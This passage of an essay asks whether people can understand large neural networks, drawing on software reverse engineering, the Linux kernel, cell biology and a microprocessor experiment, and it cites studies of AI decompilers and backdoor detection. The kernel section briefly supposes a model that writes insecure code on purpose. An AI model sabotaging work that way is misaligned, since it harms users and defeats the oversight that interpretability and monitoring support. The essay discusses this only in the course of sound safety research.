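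The difference matters because programs that behave similarly can be structured very differently. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models an executable program and its documentation and asked them to write a new program that behaved the same way. The models tended to put everything into one file, in a style quite unlike human-written code. Even if such a copy passed every test, its structure would be a poor guide to the original's. The same applies to Segerie's proposal to rewrite a language model as a readable program.

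So Wine and Samba are weak evidence that people have understood large binaries. They show that patient outsiders can learn the behaviour of a closed system well enough to replace parts of it.

### How experts read a binary

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) studied 16 practitioners with at least three years' experience. Each chose a program they had recently reverse-engineered and repeated the process on a shared screen while an interviewer asked about their decisions. Most chose malware, applications, system software or the firmware of devices such as routers. The original work had taken from several hours to several weeks.

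None of the 16 participants knew in advance how their program was organised, so they began by looking for an overview. Fifteen listed the pieces of text in the binary and its calls to standard functions, such as those that open files. One ran a program and saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version. He searched the binary for its text, expecting to find the licence check nearby.

Next, they scanned promising functions for familiar patterns. One participant was studying a card game and came to a short function with no obvious purpose. He noticed that it filled in the values from 0 to 51, guessed that they represented a deck of cards, and soon stopped reading because he knew enough.

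Once the participants had a definite hypothesis, they tested it, usually by running the program under conditions they chose. One participant suspected that some malware used an encryption method called Blowfish, so they downloaded a public version of it, ran both programs on a file of zeros, and compared the results. Participants read code line by line only when it was simple or when running the program was too much trouble. The interviewers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

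The study's sample was too small to show how common or effective these habits are, and people who get to choose which project to demonstrate may choose one that went well. But experts have good reason to avoid close reading. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about decompiled snippets of fewer than 150 lines. At that pace, one person working full-time would need more than 90 years to get through a closed-source program of 43 million lines, about the length of the Linux kernel, and would have answered only a few questions about each snippet.

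In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recorded similar advice from Itay Yona, an expert in reverse-engineering software and hardware. Yona runs a program on many inputs, guesses how a programmer would have written it, and looks for evidence that distinguishes between the guesses. Beginners get lost in details, while experts think about the higher-level structure and look closely only at the parts that matter.

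For example, suppose someone wants to find where Photoshop checks its serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up, so they set the program to pause whenever it is about to open one, enter a wrong number, and see where it stops. The chain of functions running at that moment leads back to the check. They have found the relevant code in an enormous program without learning anything about how it edits pictures.

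Nanda had assumed that reverse engineers usually try to turn a whole program back into source code, and was surprised to learn that they rarely attempt this and that it is extremely hard. This weakens the first premise of the argument from software. Professionals have answered many difficult questions about very large binaries, but that is mostly evidence for partial understanding. It supports understanding on demand only for questions that people can answer by examining a small part of the program.

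Nanda saw a possible lesson for interpretability. Researchers could choose a behaviour, train a toy network to produce it, and study how the toy network does it. They could then search a large model for the same patterns and treat any they found as suggestive evidence.

Some reverse-engineering techniques transfer less easily to neural networks. A binary contains text and calls to named system functions, which give an investigator somewhere to start, but weights contain neither. Programs also usually store their inputs in standard formats. Nanda calls this a big difference in his notes, because working out how a network represents its inputs is a large part of the work.

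Experts also rely on programs being written by people. One of Votipka and colleagues' participants could tell when a decompiler had made a mistake because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd". Training quite often produces odd methods, such as the use of waves to add binary numbers in Primozic's small network. An investigator can still discover such methods by experiment, but without the knowledge of programmers' habits that makes expert guessing so efficient.

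Yona also gave Nanda a general reason for optimism: if a computer can make sense of a program, a person should be able to too. This holds for encrypted software, because the program has to decrypt its instructions before the processor can run them, and an investigator can copy them at that moment. The argument is less reassuring for neural networks, because a processor can multiply the matrices without ever producing a version that people can read.

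Even with ordinary software, experts can guess wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Most analysts who first looked at a piece of malware called fast16 took it for a rootkit, a program that conceals an intruder's presence. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, AI models working alone made the same plausible mistake and could not get past it. The original analysis took an expert three weeks of dedicated work, but a less experienced analyst assisted by the models could do it in eight to ten hours.

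### What AI systems can recover

AI systems have since become much better at working alone. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tested them on SRE-Bench, a set of 19 programs averaging about 17,000 lines. Experts wrote the programs from scratch and kept them private, because a model that recognises a well-known program can skip much of the work. The team varied the compiler settings and added protections against analysis to produce 262 binaries, with six tasks each. Some of the programs are games, in which the AI system has to trigger secret behaviours that normal play never reaches. Others are file compressors, for which it has to work out a private format and decode archives exactly.

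In the standard public test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for 31.5% of the binaries and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra did far better with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off and no limit on spending. It succeeded on the first try at 88.0% of tasks, against 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. With four tries at each task, the rates rose to 99.2% for Astra and 68.7% for Sol. Spence and colleagues caution that without a grader, it is still hard to tell which attempt is correct.

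The models also used tools that people had built over decades. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) reports that nearly every attempt used a disassembler or decompiler, whatever the model's score. Before Astra's release, individual attempts cost from about $7 to more than $130, far less than weeks of an expert's time would cost.

These results are strong evidence that labour is no longer the main obstacle to answering hard questions about medium-sized binaries. They are weaker evidence about networks. When Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of trained networks, without any tools, it mostly failed to work out the rules of the games the networks played. Removing the names from binaries also made the models do worse on SRE-Bench, while compiler optimisation made little difference. Spence and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on words than on reasoning about instructions.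 If so, weights are especially hard for them to read.

Readable code that an AI system produces from a binary may also behave differently from the binary. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) tested for this by running original functions and their decompiled versions on the same large set of automatically generated inputs.

One example is a function that converts an item's number into a position on a grid. Items fill the grid in vertical bands six columns wide, except that the last band can be narrower. A grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high has two full bands, each holding 6 × 8 = 48 items, and a last band of four columns. Item 100 is past the first 96 items, so it belongs in the last band, which starts at column 12. The original function correctly returns column 12, row 6.

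The AI decompiler SK2Decompile produced clean code that used one variable for both the normal band width, which is six, and the width of the last band. For item 100 this variable is four, so the function calculates that each earlier band holds only 4 × 8 = 32 items and that the last band starts at column 8. It returns column 8, row −2, which is not on the grid. The code had passed all ten tests supplied with the function because none of them reached the last band. Two traditional decompilers, Ghidra and Hex-Rays, produced uglier code that gave the right answer on all 100 generated inputs.

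Across the systems Liu and colleagues tested, 4.9% of the decompiled functions that passed every supplied test behaved differently from the originals on other inputs. For the worst system, the figure was 13%. When the strongest rewriting model tidied up Ghidra's output for functions from real software libraries, the share that compiled rose from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. AI decompilers tend to fill gaps with plausible inventions, whereas traditional decompilers leave visible placeholders for what they cannot recover.

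The inventions can hide what an investigator is looking for. Liu and colleagues also decompiled 287 functions with publicly known security flaws. For some systems, the crash that exposes the flaw disappeared in up to a tenth of cases, so someone who checked the readable version for that flaw could conclude that the original was safe.

Astra was not among the systems tested, and its error rate may be lower. Kohli and colleagues tested AI decompilers on 45,000 samples and likewise found that larger models and repeated attempts to fix compilation errors helped, but that the tools did much worse on languages other than C. An AI system that explains neural networks would be working with even less familiar material, and researchers would have to test its explanations on far more than a few convenient inputs.

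### Who understands the Linux kernel

The kernel also shows how much people understand about a very large system when they have readable code. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk used four counting tools on a test version of the kernel and found about 43.2 million lines. Reading them at one line per second, 40 hours a week, would take almost six years. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that the kernel doubled from 20 to 40 million lines between mid-2015 and January 2025. At that rate, it would grow by roughly another 12 million lines before the reader finished, so almost certainly no one person understands all of it.

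People cope by dividing the work. The source code includes a list of the maintainers of each part. *Linux Kernel Contributors And Lines of Code Statistics 2026* (Willie, 2026) reports that 2,134 developers contributed to version 6.18. More than half of the code consists of drivers, which operate particular devices. The maintainer of a network card driver can ignore nearly all the other drivers, because developers designed the kernel so that drivers seldom depend on each other.

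As a group, these developers come close to understanding on demand for many practical questions. If a machine crashes, someone can usually trace the cause. But they don't know about every fault. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 bugs for which the developers had recorded both the change that introduced the bug and the change that fixed it. Half lasted more than about eight months, and the average was 2.1 years. About 13.5% lasted at least five years and 4.2% at least ten. The oldest, which let the kernel write past the end of a block of memory, lasted 20.7 years.

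One of the longest-lived bugs was in the code that tracks network connections. The kernel counts how many things are using each connection's record, and frees the record's memory when the count reaches zero. When the kernel has to pause while listing the connections, it adds one to the count of the record where it stopped, so that the record isn't freed. If it paused twice at the same record, it added one each time but later subtracted only one, so the count never returned to zero and the kernel never freed the memory. Over time, this could stop parts of the system from shutting down properly.

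A developer introduced this bug in August 2006 while fixing another, and it remained until August 2025. The missing check was one short condition in code that anyone could read. But the bug appeared only in unusual circumstances, and reproducing it took about 20 minutes of running a particular stress test in a loop.

Qu's figures leave out many bugs. Only about 28% of the changes that mention a fix identify the change that caused the problem, and the lifetimes of undiscovered bugs can't be measured. Qu also reports that developers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with none of those introduced in 2010. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because developers seldom recorded a bug's cause this way in 2010, so most quick fixes from that time would be missing from the data. Still, Qu reasonably credits part of the progress to automated testing tools,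 which find faults by running the code in unusual ways.

These were all accidents, but deliberately hidden behaviour can be hard to find even for an investigator who knows what to look for. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the testers hid backdoors (secret ways in for an attacker) in binaries of about 40 megabytes and gave AI models reverse-engineering tools. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 49% of them. Newer models may well do better, but finding one backdoor does not show that there are no others.

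If researchers understood a large language model as well as developers understand the kernel, they could probably trace most bad behaviour to its cause once someone had noticed it, and they might be able to correct it without retraining the whole model. That would be a great advance, but they could not promise that the model would never write insecure code on purpose, because that promise depends on behaviour nobody has yet seen. They would still need other safeguards, such as testing and monitoring, as users of the kernel do.

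## The argument from cell biology, and what biologists have achieved

Nobody designed the cell, so biologists have no original plan to recover. In that respect, a cell is more like a trained network than an operating system is. Evolution keeps changes that help organisms reproduce, training keeps changes that improve a network's outputs, and neither process favours changes that people can follow. Biologists have still learned a lot about how cells work, which gives interpretability researchers some reason to hope they can do the same for networks.

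### Features as the cells of a network

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying neural networks the way early microscopists studied living things. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a network's overall behaviour. The team wanted to examine single neurons, and even single weights, for thousands of hours if necessary. They pointed out that cell biology is more than careful zoology, because seeing cells gave people a new thing to study and new questions to ask. They hoped features would prove to be a similar discovery.

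In 1839, Theodor Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a distinct thing and a building block of the organism, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong, because cells come from other cells. Olah and colleagues made three bold claims about neural networks, knowing that any of them might prove just as wrong: that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

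Olah and colleagues had expected to find a mess inside the vision model InceptionV1, but parts of it were surprisingly orderly. The model must distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and over three layers it keeps separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other, then join in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. A cruder network could have responded to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases", and they borrowed the word "motif" from biology for patterns that recur. Motifs save work because someone who has understood one can recognise it wherever it appears.

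Other parts were much less orderly. One neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If two connected neurons have five unrelated meanings each, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can consider these one at a time. One layer contained a clean car detector, but the next layer spread it over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of this one model.

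The comparison has remained in use, and Anthropic later titled a study of one of its models *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Olah and colleagues also took comfort from the history of the microscope, which scientists neglected for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings made with one, including the first picture of a cell. This history shows that a field can look unscientific at first and still succeed. It is poor evidence that interpretability will succeed, since people remember the early microscope because cells turned out to matter.

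### Access that biologists don't have

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, thinks neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts writes that biologists "seem undaunted" by their own task.

Interpretability researchers have much better access to what they study than biologists do. To see what is happening inside a cell, biologists usually have to kill it, average over millions of cells, or attach glowing labels to a few kinds of molecule. Interpretability researchers can read any number in a network without disturbing it. If they change one and run the same input again, they know that the change caused any difference in the output. Biologists can't be as sure, because no two cells are ever in exactly the same state. Interpretability researchers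 can also calculate how much a tiny change to any weight would affect the output. They can save copies of the network throughout training and see when a circuit first appeared, while the early stages of the cell's evolution left almost no trace. If a network is too complicated, they can train a smaller one on part of the task, or change the training to make the network easier to understand.

Potts's description needs two qualifications. Nobody designed the algorithm that people want to understand, because training produced it. And a network is closed only while it computes an output. When a chatbot searches the web and acts on the results, its behavior depends on much besides its weights.

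Potts is right that neural network researchers are free of the biologists' worst handicap, but good access solves only the problem of measurement. Many parts of a cell are already separate. A biochemist can purify a protein, and its gene has a start and an end. A feature spread over hundreds of neurons has no such boundary, so researchers have to find out which direction in the activations it corresponds to before they can study it.

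### Why biologists know more

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the comparison with biology is discouraging. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that biologists know more about organisms than interpretability researchers know about AI, even though biologists can't read off the position of every atom. They add that neuroscientists know more about AI researchers' brains than those researchers know about their AIs. They think this is partly because the biological sciences are older and better funded, but also take it as a sign that interpretability is hard.

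They like the field, and once urged a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. But they judge it by the standard of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose builders could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant. Interpretability researchers' knowledge of most activations is more like a biochemist's knowledge of a protein that seems to have some connection with Parkinson's disease.

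Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the present state of knowledge, but it is hard to tell how much interpretability lags behind biology because its subject is harder and how much because the field is younger. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights. Hooke published his picture of a cell in the 1660s, and about 170 years passed before Schwann made his claims. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much funding. A field that young and small could be far behind biology even if its subject were easier.

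A better reason for pessimism is that neural networks keep changing. A biologist who learns something about *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, adds to what others learned about it decades ago. The result often applies to other species too, because living things inherited much of their machinery from common ancestors. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and each generation tends to be much more complex than the last.

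How much knowledge carries over from one network to another therefore depends on whether similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues imagined a world in which every species had cells with completely different proteins and internal structures. Biologists there might stop studying cells in general and focus on a few important species. They admitted that their evidence that neural networks are not like this was anecdotal. A couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, had been found in several vision models.

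A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a related objection, arguing that cells matter because they reproduce. A little mould on food turns the food into more mould, which is how something so small has such large effects. Plenty of small structures don't spread like this, and it is doubtful that features do. The objection doesn't bear directly on whether people can understand features, since clocks don't reproduce either and are easy to understand. But reproduction is why cells in different species share so much. If similar features appear in different networks, there must be some other reason, such as similar training data, and researchers can't assume that the similarity goes as deep.

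### Whether evolution produces parts that people can read

The comparison with biology helps only if a process that doesn't select for readability can still produce readable parts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used to think it couldn't. In *Book Review* (2019), Wentworth recalls a talk by a biologist who had used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit and then asked an electrical engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused, saying that nobody had designed the circuit for people to understand. The biologist thought organisms had the same problem. Wentworth came to disagree after reading Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, where Alon argues that biological systems have an "inherent simplicity".

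Much of Alon's evidence comes from *E. coli*, which has about 4,500 proteins. About 300 of them are transcription factors, which switch genes on or off in response to conditions such as starvation or damaged DNA. Some transcription factors control others, so together they form a network. Alon analyses a map of this network with 424 nodes and 519 connections, in which 40 nodes regulate themselves. If the connections ran at random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to the node it came from, so about 519/424 ≈ 1.2 nodes would regulate themselves.

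Another common pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which X controls Y, and X and Y both control Z. There are about 424³ ways to choose X, Y and Z, and in a random network each of the three connections would exist with probability 519/424². A random network would therefore have about (519/424)³ loops on average, or a little under two, whereas the real network has 42.

A cell can use a feed-forward loop to filter out short signals. Suppose Z switches on only when X and Y are both present, and Y takes several minutes to build up after X appears. A brief burst of X ends before there is enough Y, so Z stays off. If X persists, Y builds up and Z switches on. Many of the same motifs occur in networks of interacting proteins and in networks of nerve cells.

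Alon also discusses jobs that only a few designs can do. Many cells respond to a change in their surroundings and then return to exactly the same baseline, even if the surroundings stay changed. Let X be the level of a signal inside the cell and X\* its baseline, and suppose another molecule, M, suppresses X and changes at the rate

dM/dt = k(X − X\*)

where k is a positive constant. When something outside the cell pushes X above X\*, M rises and pushes X back down. The system can settle only when M stops changing, which happens only when X = X\*. So if it settles at all, it returns to the same baseline, whatever the strength of the stimulus or the value of k. A biologist who recognises this design can predict the cell's behaviour without measuring every detail of its chemistry. The human body keeps blood glucose near 5 millimoles per litre in much the same way, with the number of insulin-producing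 cells in the role of M.

A process in a cell can look wasteful and still have a purpose. When the machinery that builds proteins binds a molecule, it uses energy on a side reaction and then waits before the next step. Wrong molecules fall off sooner than right ones, so the delay reduces errors.

Some readers of the review weren't convinced. One pointed out that a textbook contains only the mechanisms biologists have worked out, so it would look much the same if most of the cell were impossible to understand. The maps may have a similar bias, because loops and complicated connections are harder to detect than simple ones. Another reader noted that tangled computer code isn't random either. It is hard to follow because many of its parts depend on each other, and a count of motifs doesn't show whether people can understand how the parts work together.

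Wentworth replied that there will always be systems nobody has understood *yet*. How strongly that lack of understanding suggests a system is unreadable depends on who has tried to understand it and how hard. Wentworth had also declared many systems hopelessly opaque and had usually been wrong. Still, Wentworth agreed that some systems really are opaque, giving cryptography as the main example, and could not say precisely how they differ from cells.

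Alon's book refutes the engineer's general claim by showing that evolution has produced at least some mechanisms that people can follow step by step. But the critics are right that nobody can estimate from the book how much of a cell is readable. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, take a position in between. New functions arise when evolution recruits a structure that already exists, which leaves clumsy workarounds in the cell. Even so, they think biologists can discover what many unexplained genes do by looking for functions as an engineer would.

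### The simplest cell anyone has built

One way to estimate how much of a cell people understand is to pick an organism and check whether biologists know what each of its genes does. In 2016, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues made a bacterium well suited to this, described in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*. They wanted a cell so simple that biologists could determine what every gene does.

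They started from a 901-gene synthetic copy of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats. They chose which genes to remove using existing biological knowledge and experiments that disabled one gene at a time by inserting DNA into it, a form of ablation. Their first design left out 440 genes that seemed unnecessary. They built it in eight sections and tested each section in a cell that was otherwise unmodified. Only one section produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

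The ablation experiments had missed many genes that a cell can survive without but needs to grow well. Cells also have pairs of genes that can do the same vital job. Disabling either gene does no visible harm, so an experimenter may conclude that neither matters, although a cell without both would die. Researchers who switch off part of a language model face the same problem when other parts take over. Hutchison and colleagues needed better data and three more rounds of design, construction and testing to produce their final cell, syn3.0. It has 473 genes and doubles every three hours, compared with every hour for the original.

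They then sorted the genes by how much was known about them. Of these, 324 had at least a plausible specific function. For another 84, biologists knew only the general type of function, for instance that a protein carries something across the cell membrane but not what it carries. The function of the other 65 was unknown. So biologists couldn't say exactly what 149 of the genes (31%) do, even though the cell needs nearly all of them to live or grow properly.

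Biologists' understanding of the known genes is still an impressive achievement. These genes encode most of the machinery that copies genetic information and turns it into proteins, much of which biologists have studied exhaustively. But a gene's function describes only what one part does, so someone who knew all 473 functions might still be unable to say how the parts work together to keep the cell alive.

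Biologists have investigated the missing functions starting from both the cell's chemistry and its genes. In *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019), Breuer and colleagues reconstructed the cell's chemistry and listed jobs that something in the cell probably does but that nobody could match to a gene. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026), Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues studied 56 proteins that still had no useful description. They compared the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins and found informative similarities for 16. One resembles proteins that carry sugars or components of DNA across membranes. The cell has genes for processing certain sugars, but nobody had found the protein that lets those sugars in. This may be that protein, though biologists will need experiments to find out.

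Several of the proteins resemble enzymes but have lost the parts that make those enzymes work, yet the cell seems to need them. Others resemble toxins, or the antitoxins that bacteria make to neutralise them, although syn3.0 lives in a rich broth with no parasites to fight. Some of these genes may only appear to be necessary. DNA inserted into one gene can disturb its neighbours, which leads experimenters to conclude that the wrong gene is necessary. An antitoxin can also seem necessary only because removing it leaves the toxin active. But syn3.0 has lost one of these toxins, and disabling the matching antitoxin still slows its growth, so the antitoxin may have another, unidentified function.

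Mushegian and colleagues estimate that the function of about 15% of the genes is still unknown. This is not directly comparable with the 2016 figure of 31%, which included 84 genes whose general type was already known. It is fairer to start from the 65 genes whose function was completely unknown. On a rough count, about 40 of these remain if all the new predictions hold up. So in ten years, biologists have found at least a tentative answer for perhaps a third of the hardest cases in the simplest cell available.

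### *E. coli*'s unexplained genes

Syn3.0 is a recent and rather specialised organism, but biologists have studied *E. coli* for generations. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (Ghatak, King and colleagues, 2019) combined four databases and found no experimental evidence of function for 1,600 of the bacterium's 4,623 genes, or 34.6%. All but 111 of the 1,600 had at least some indirect evidence of function.

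Computer predictions have since added more clues, but they aren't experimental evidence. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (2023) reports that about 30% of the genes were still incompletely characterised. The researchers trained a neural network to predict what kind of chemical reaction a protein speeds up, and it made predictions for 464 of the poorly understood proteins.

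Part of the gap is due to biologists' choices about what to study. *Global Functional Atlas of Escherichia coli Encompassing Previously Uncharacterized Proteins* (2009) counts the publications on each of 4,225 proteins. The average was surprisingly low, and many proteins apparently had none, because scientific interests and technical convenience had guided the research. Ghatak and colleagues also found that the unexplained genes tend to be less active than others. These findings support Wentworth's reply to the critics, since the failure to explain a gene that hardly anyone has studied is weak evidence that its mechanism is unreadable. But they also show that a large, well-funded field can work on one organism for decades without studying all of its parts. Interpretability researchers may be able to avoid this by using AI systems to examine millions of features automatically.

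### Simulated cells and a mapped worm

Biologists have also tried to combine the known parts in mathematical models. *Network-based mathematical modeling in cell and developmental biology* (2024) outlines this work, which began with models of metabolism in the 1990s. The first model of a whole cell, in 2012, covered nearly all the molecules in *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes and is related to syn3.0's parent. Other teams are modeling *E. coli*. Ghatak and colleagues point out that the unexplained genes are a problem for anyone who builds such a model, because a simulation can't include a function that nobody has identified.

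The minimal cell is a popular subject for this work, and researchers have simulated a version of it, syn3A, through a whole cycle of growth and division. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) presents a more detailed model containing 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules, but this model has only half the diameter of a real cell, and so about an eighth of the volume.

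Interpretability researchers don't need to build an equivalent of a whole-cell model, because they can run the network itself and get exactly the behaviour they want to explain. Biologists would regard a model that exactly reproduced a cell's behaviour as a triumph. But a whole-cell model has one advantage over a network, because people wrote its equations and know what each quantity stands for.

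The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the usual example of a system that people have mapped but don't understand. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a nearly complete diagram of how its 302 neurons connect, after years of tracing them through electron microscope images of thin slices. Using this wiring, and by killing particular neurons with a laser, biologists identified the small circuit that makes the worm back away from a touch on the head. But forty years after the diagram was published, nobody can use it to predict everything the worm will do.

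The worm's 302 neurons are few by the standards of artificial networks, but its wiring diagram shows only where they connect. It doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another, or reliably show whether it excites or inhibits. Neurons also influence each other through chemicals that drift beyond the connections. An interpretability researcher in the same position would have a list of a network's connections without the weights. The worm is therefore evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough, but not that people would still fail if they had the weights.

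Missing data may explain much of the slow progress in biology, as the title of *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* (2022) suggests. If so, that slow progress is weaker evidence against interpretability than it seems, because interpretability researchers have a complete record of the numbers inside a network.

### Using what nobody fully understands

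People can often use or repair a system long before they understand it fully. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and by the mid-1940s doctors were treating large numbers of patients with the substance responsible, penicillin. Biochemists took until the 1960s to work out in detail how it blocks an enzyme that bacteria need to build their cell walls, and by then it had saved many lives. Doctors still use it against bacteria that have many genes whose functions are unknown.

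Finding the mechanism was still useful. It explains why penicillin does so little harm to human cells and why it is useless against mycoplasmas, the group of bacteria that syn3.0 comes from, since neither has cell walls. A doctor who knew only that penicillin kills bacteria might have learned of this exception from a failed treatment.

Researchers have made repairs of this sort to language models. In 2024, people noticed that chatbots often called 9.11 bigger than 9.9. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration by the research lab Transluce, which looked at what was active inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it made this mistake. Some of the strongest activations related to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to dates or to Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.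 Yudkowsky applauded the work, but remarked that such a repair would be trivial in a five-line program and that it brought nobody closer to knowing how language models talk like people.

People can reasonably act on partial knowledge when they can see failures and recover from them. Doctors tested penicillin on patients, and when resistant bacteria spread, they turned to other drugs. Partial knowledge is much less reassuring to someone who fears a single disastrous failure by a powerful AI system, because that failure could come from a part of the system that nobody has explained.

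### A precedent for partial understanding

Biologists haven't fully understood any organism, even a cell with 473 genes that they built for the purpose, so biology offers no precedent for fully understanding a large network. This doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, since biologists work with incomplete data and have barely looked at many genes. But their record is good evidence that people can, over several decades, find many correct and useful explanations of a system that nobody designed. If immensely capable AI arrives as soon as Amodei expects, interpretability researchers won't have decades, and they will need their better access and help from AI systems to go much faster than biologists did.

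Biology is also hard to use as a guide because nobody has the right answers to check its findings against. Biologists may agree on how a mechanism works and be wrong without anyone noticing, and interpretability researchers who copy their methods may make the same mistakes. One way to test how reliable such methods are is to apply them to a device that engineers already understand. One biologist imagined colleagues using their methods to fix a radio, and two researchers later tried neuroscientists' methods on a simulated microprocessor.

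## Tests on machines and networks whose workings are known

An explanation of a neural network can fit every experiment researchers ran and still be wrong. But if someone designed how the system works, researchers can compare the explanation with the design.

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells die, learned from a high school mathematics teacher to try out an approach on a problem with a known solution. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on cell death, and he had begun to suspect that the more facts they collected, the less they understood. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagines biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts, knowing only that it is a box that should play music. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone finds that the music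 stops without a certain long metal rod, and names it the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds radios that play without the rod but need a graphite object instead. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two parts the radio uses.

The biologists end up with a list of every part, every connection, and the effect of every removal. With this list they can repair a radio that has a burnt-out part, because the part looks different from its counterpart in a working radio. But if several adjustable parts are out of tune, their appearance and connections don't show it. An engineer could still fix the radio, because circuit diagrams record quantities and let engineers recognise familiar patterns such as amplifiers.

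The essay is satire, and nobody gave biologists a radio to fix. Lazebnik did have a broken radio of his own, which stayed broken partly because the circuit diagram was lost. The essay's serious argument is that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one.

### Neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a real version of the experiment, described in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon, and mapped its 3,510 switching transistors accurately enough to simulate the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running ten seconds each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed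 it as if it were a brain.

They chose a processor because "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level", Jonas told Science News in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is a handful of transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered at least some of this.

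In one experiment, a form of ablation, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,560 transistors, this stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The remaining 45% made no difference. Someone who got this result from a brain might conclude that some of its cells were dedicated to a single game, such as Donkey Kong.

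No transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, since each one plays a small part in some general operation such as addition. Suppose a transistor passes a carry from one binary digit to the next, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry before its first picture appears. Disabling the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop a fourth game that needed the same carry. The experiment shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but the transistor seems specific to Donkey Kong only because of which other games were tested. Bushnaq's imaginary investigator, who looks for the Safari browser among a laptop's transistors, could make the same mistake, as could a researcher who ablates part of a language model and tests it on three tasks.

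Observing the transistors without interfering with them was also misleading. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, much as some nerve cells respond to particular sights. But they knew that none of the five transistors they picked out as examples directly controls brightness. They suspect that different stages of a game use different colours and different operations, so the colours and operations vary together.

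Other methods found things that were true but explained little. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, one pattern followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. Engineers agree that both signals matter, but knowing about them isn't enough to understand how the chip runs a program. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, where the chip keeps the numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. In Pitfall, though, the test missed the influence in the other direction. The chip also had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were a by-product of its computation.

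This result makes it harder to blame biologists' slow progress on missing data alone. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram and about 1.5 gigabytes of recordings a second, and they could change anything they liked. Interpretability researchers have the same kind of access to neural networks, so the experiment suggests that access isn't enough to understand them.

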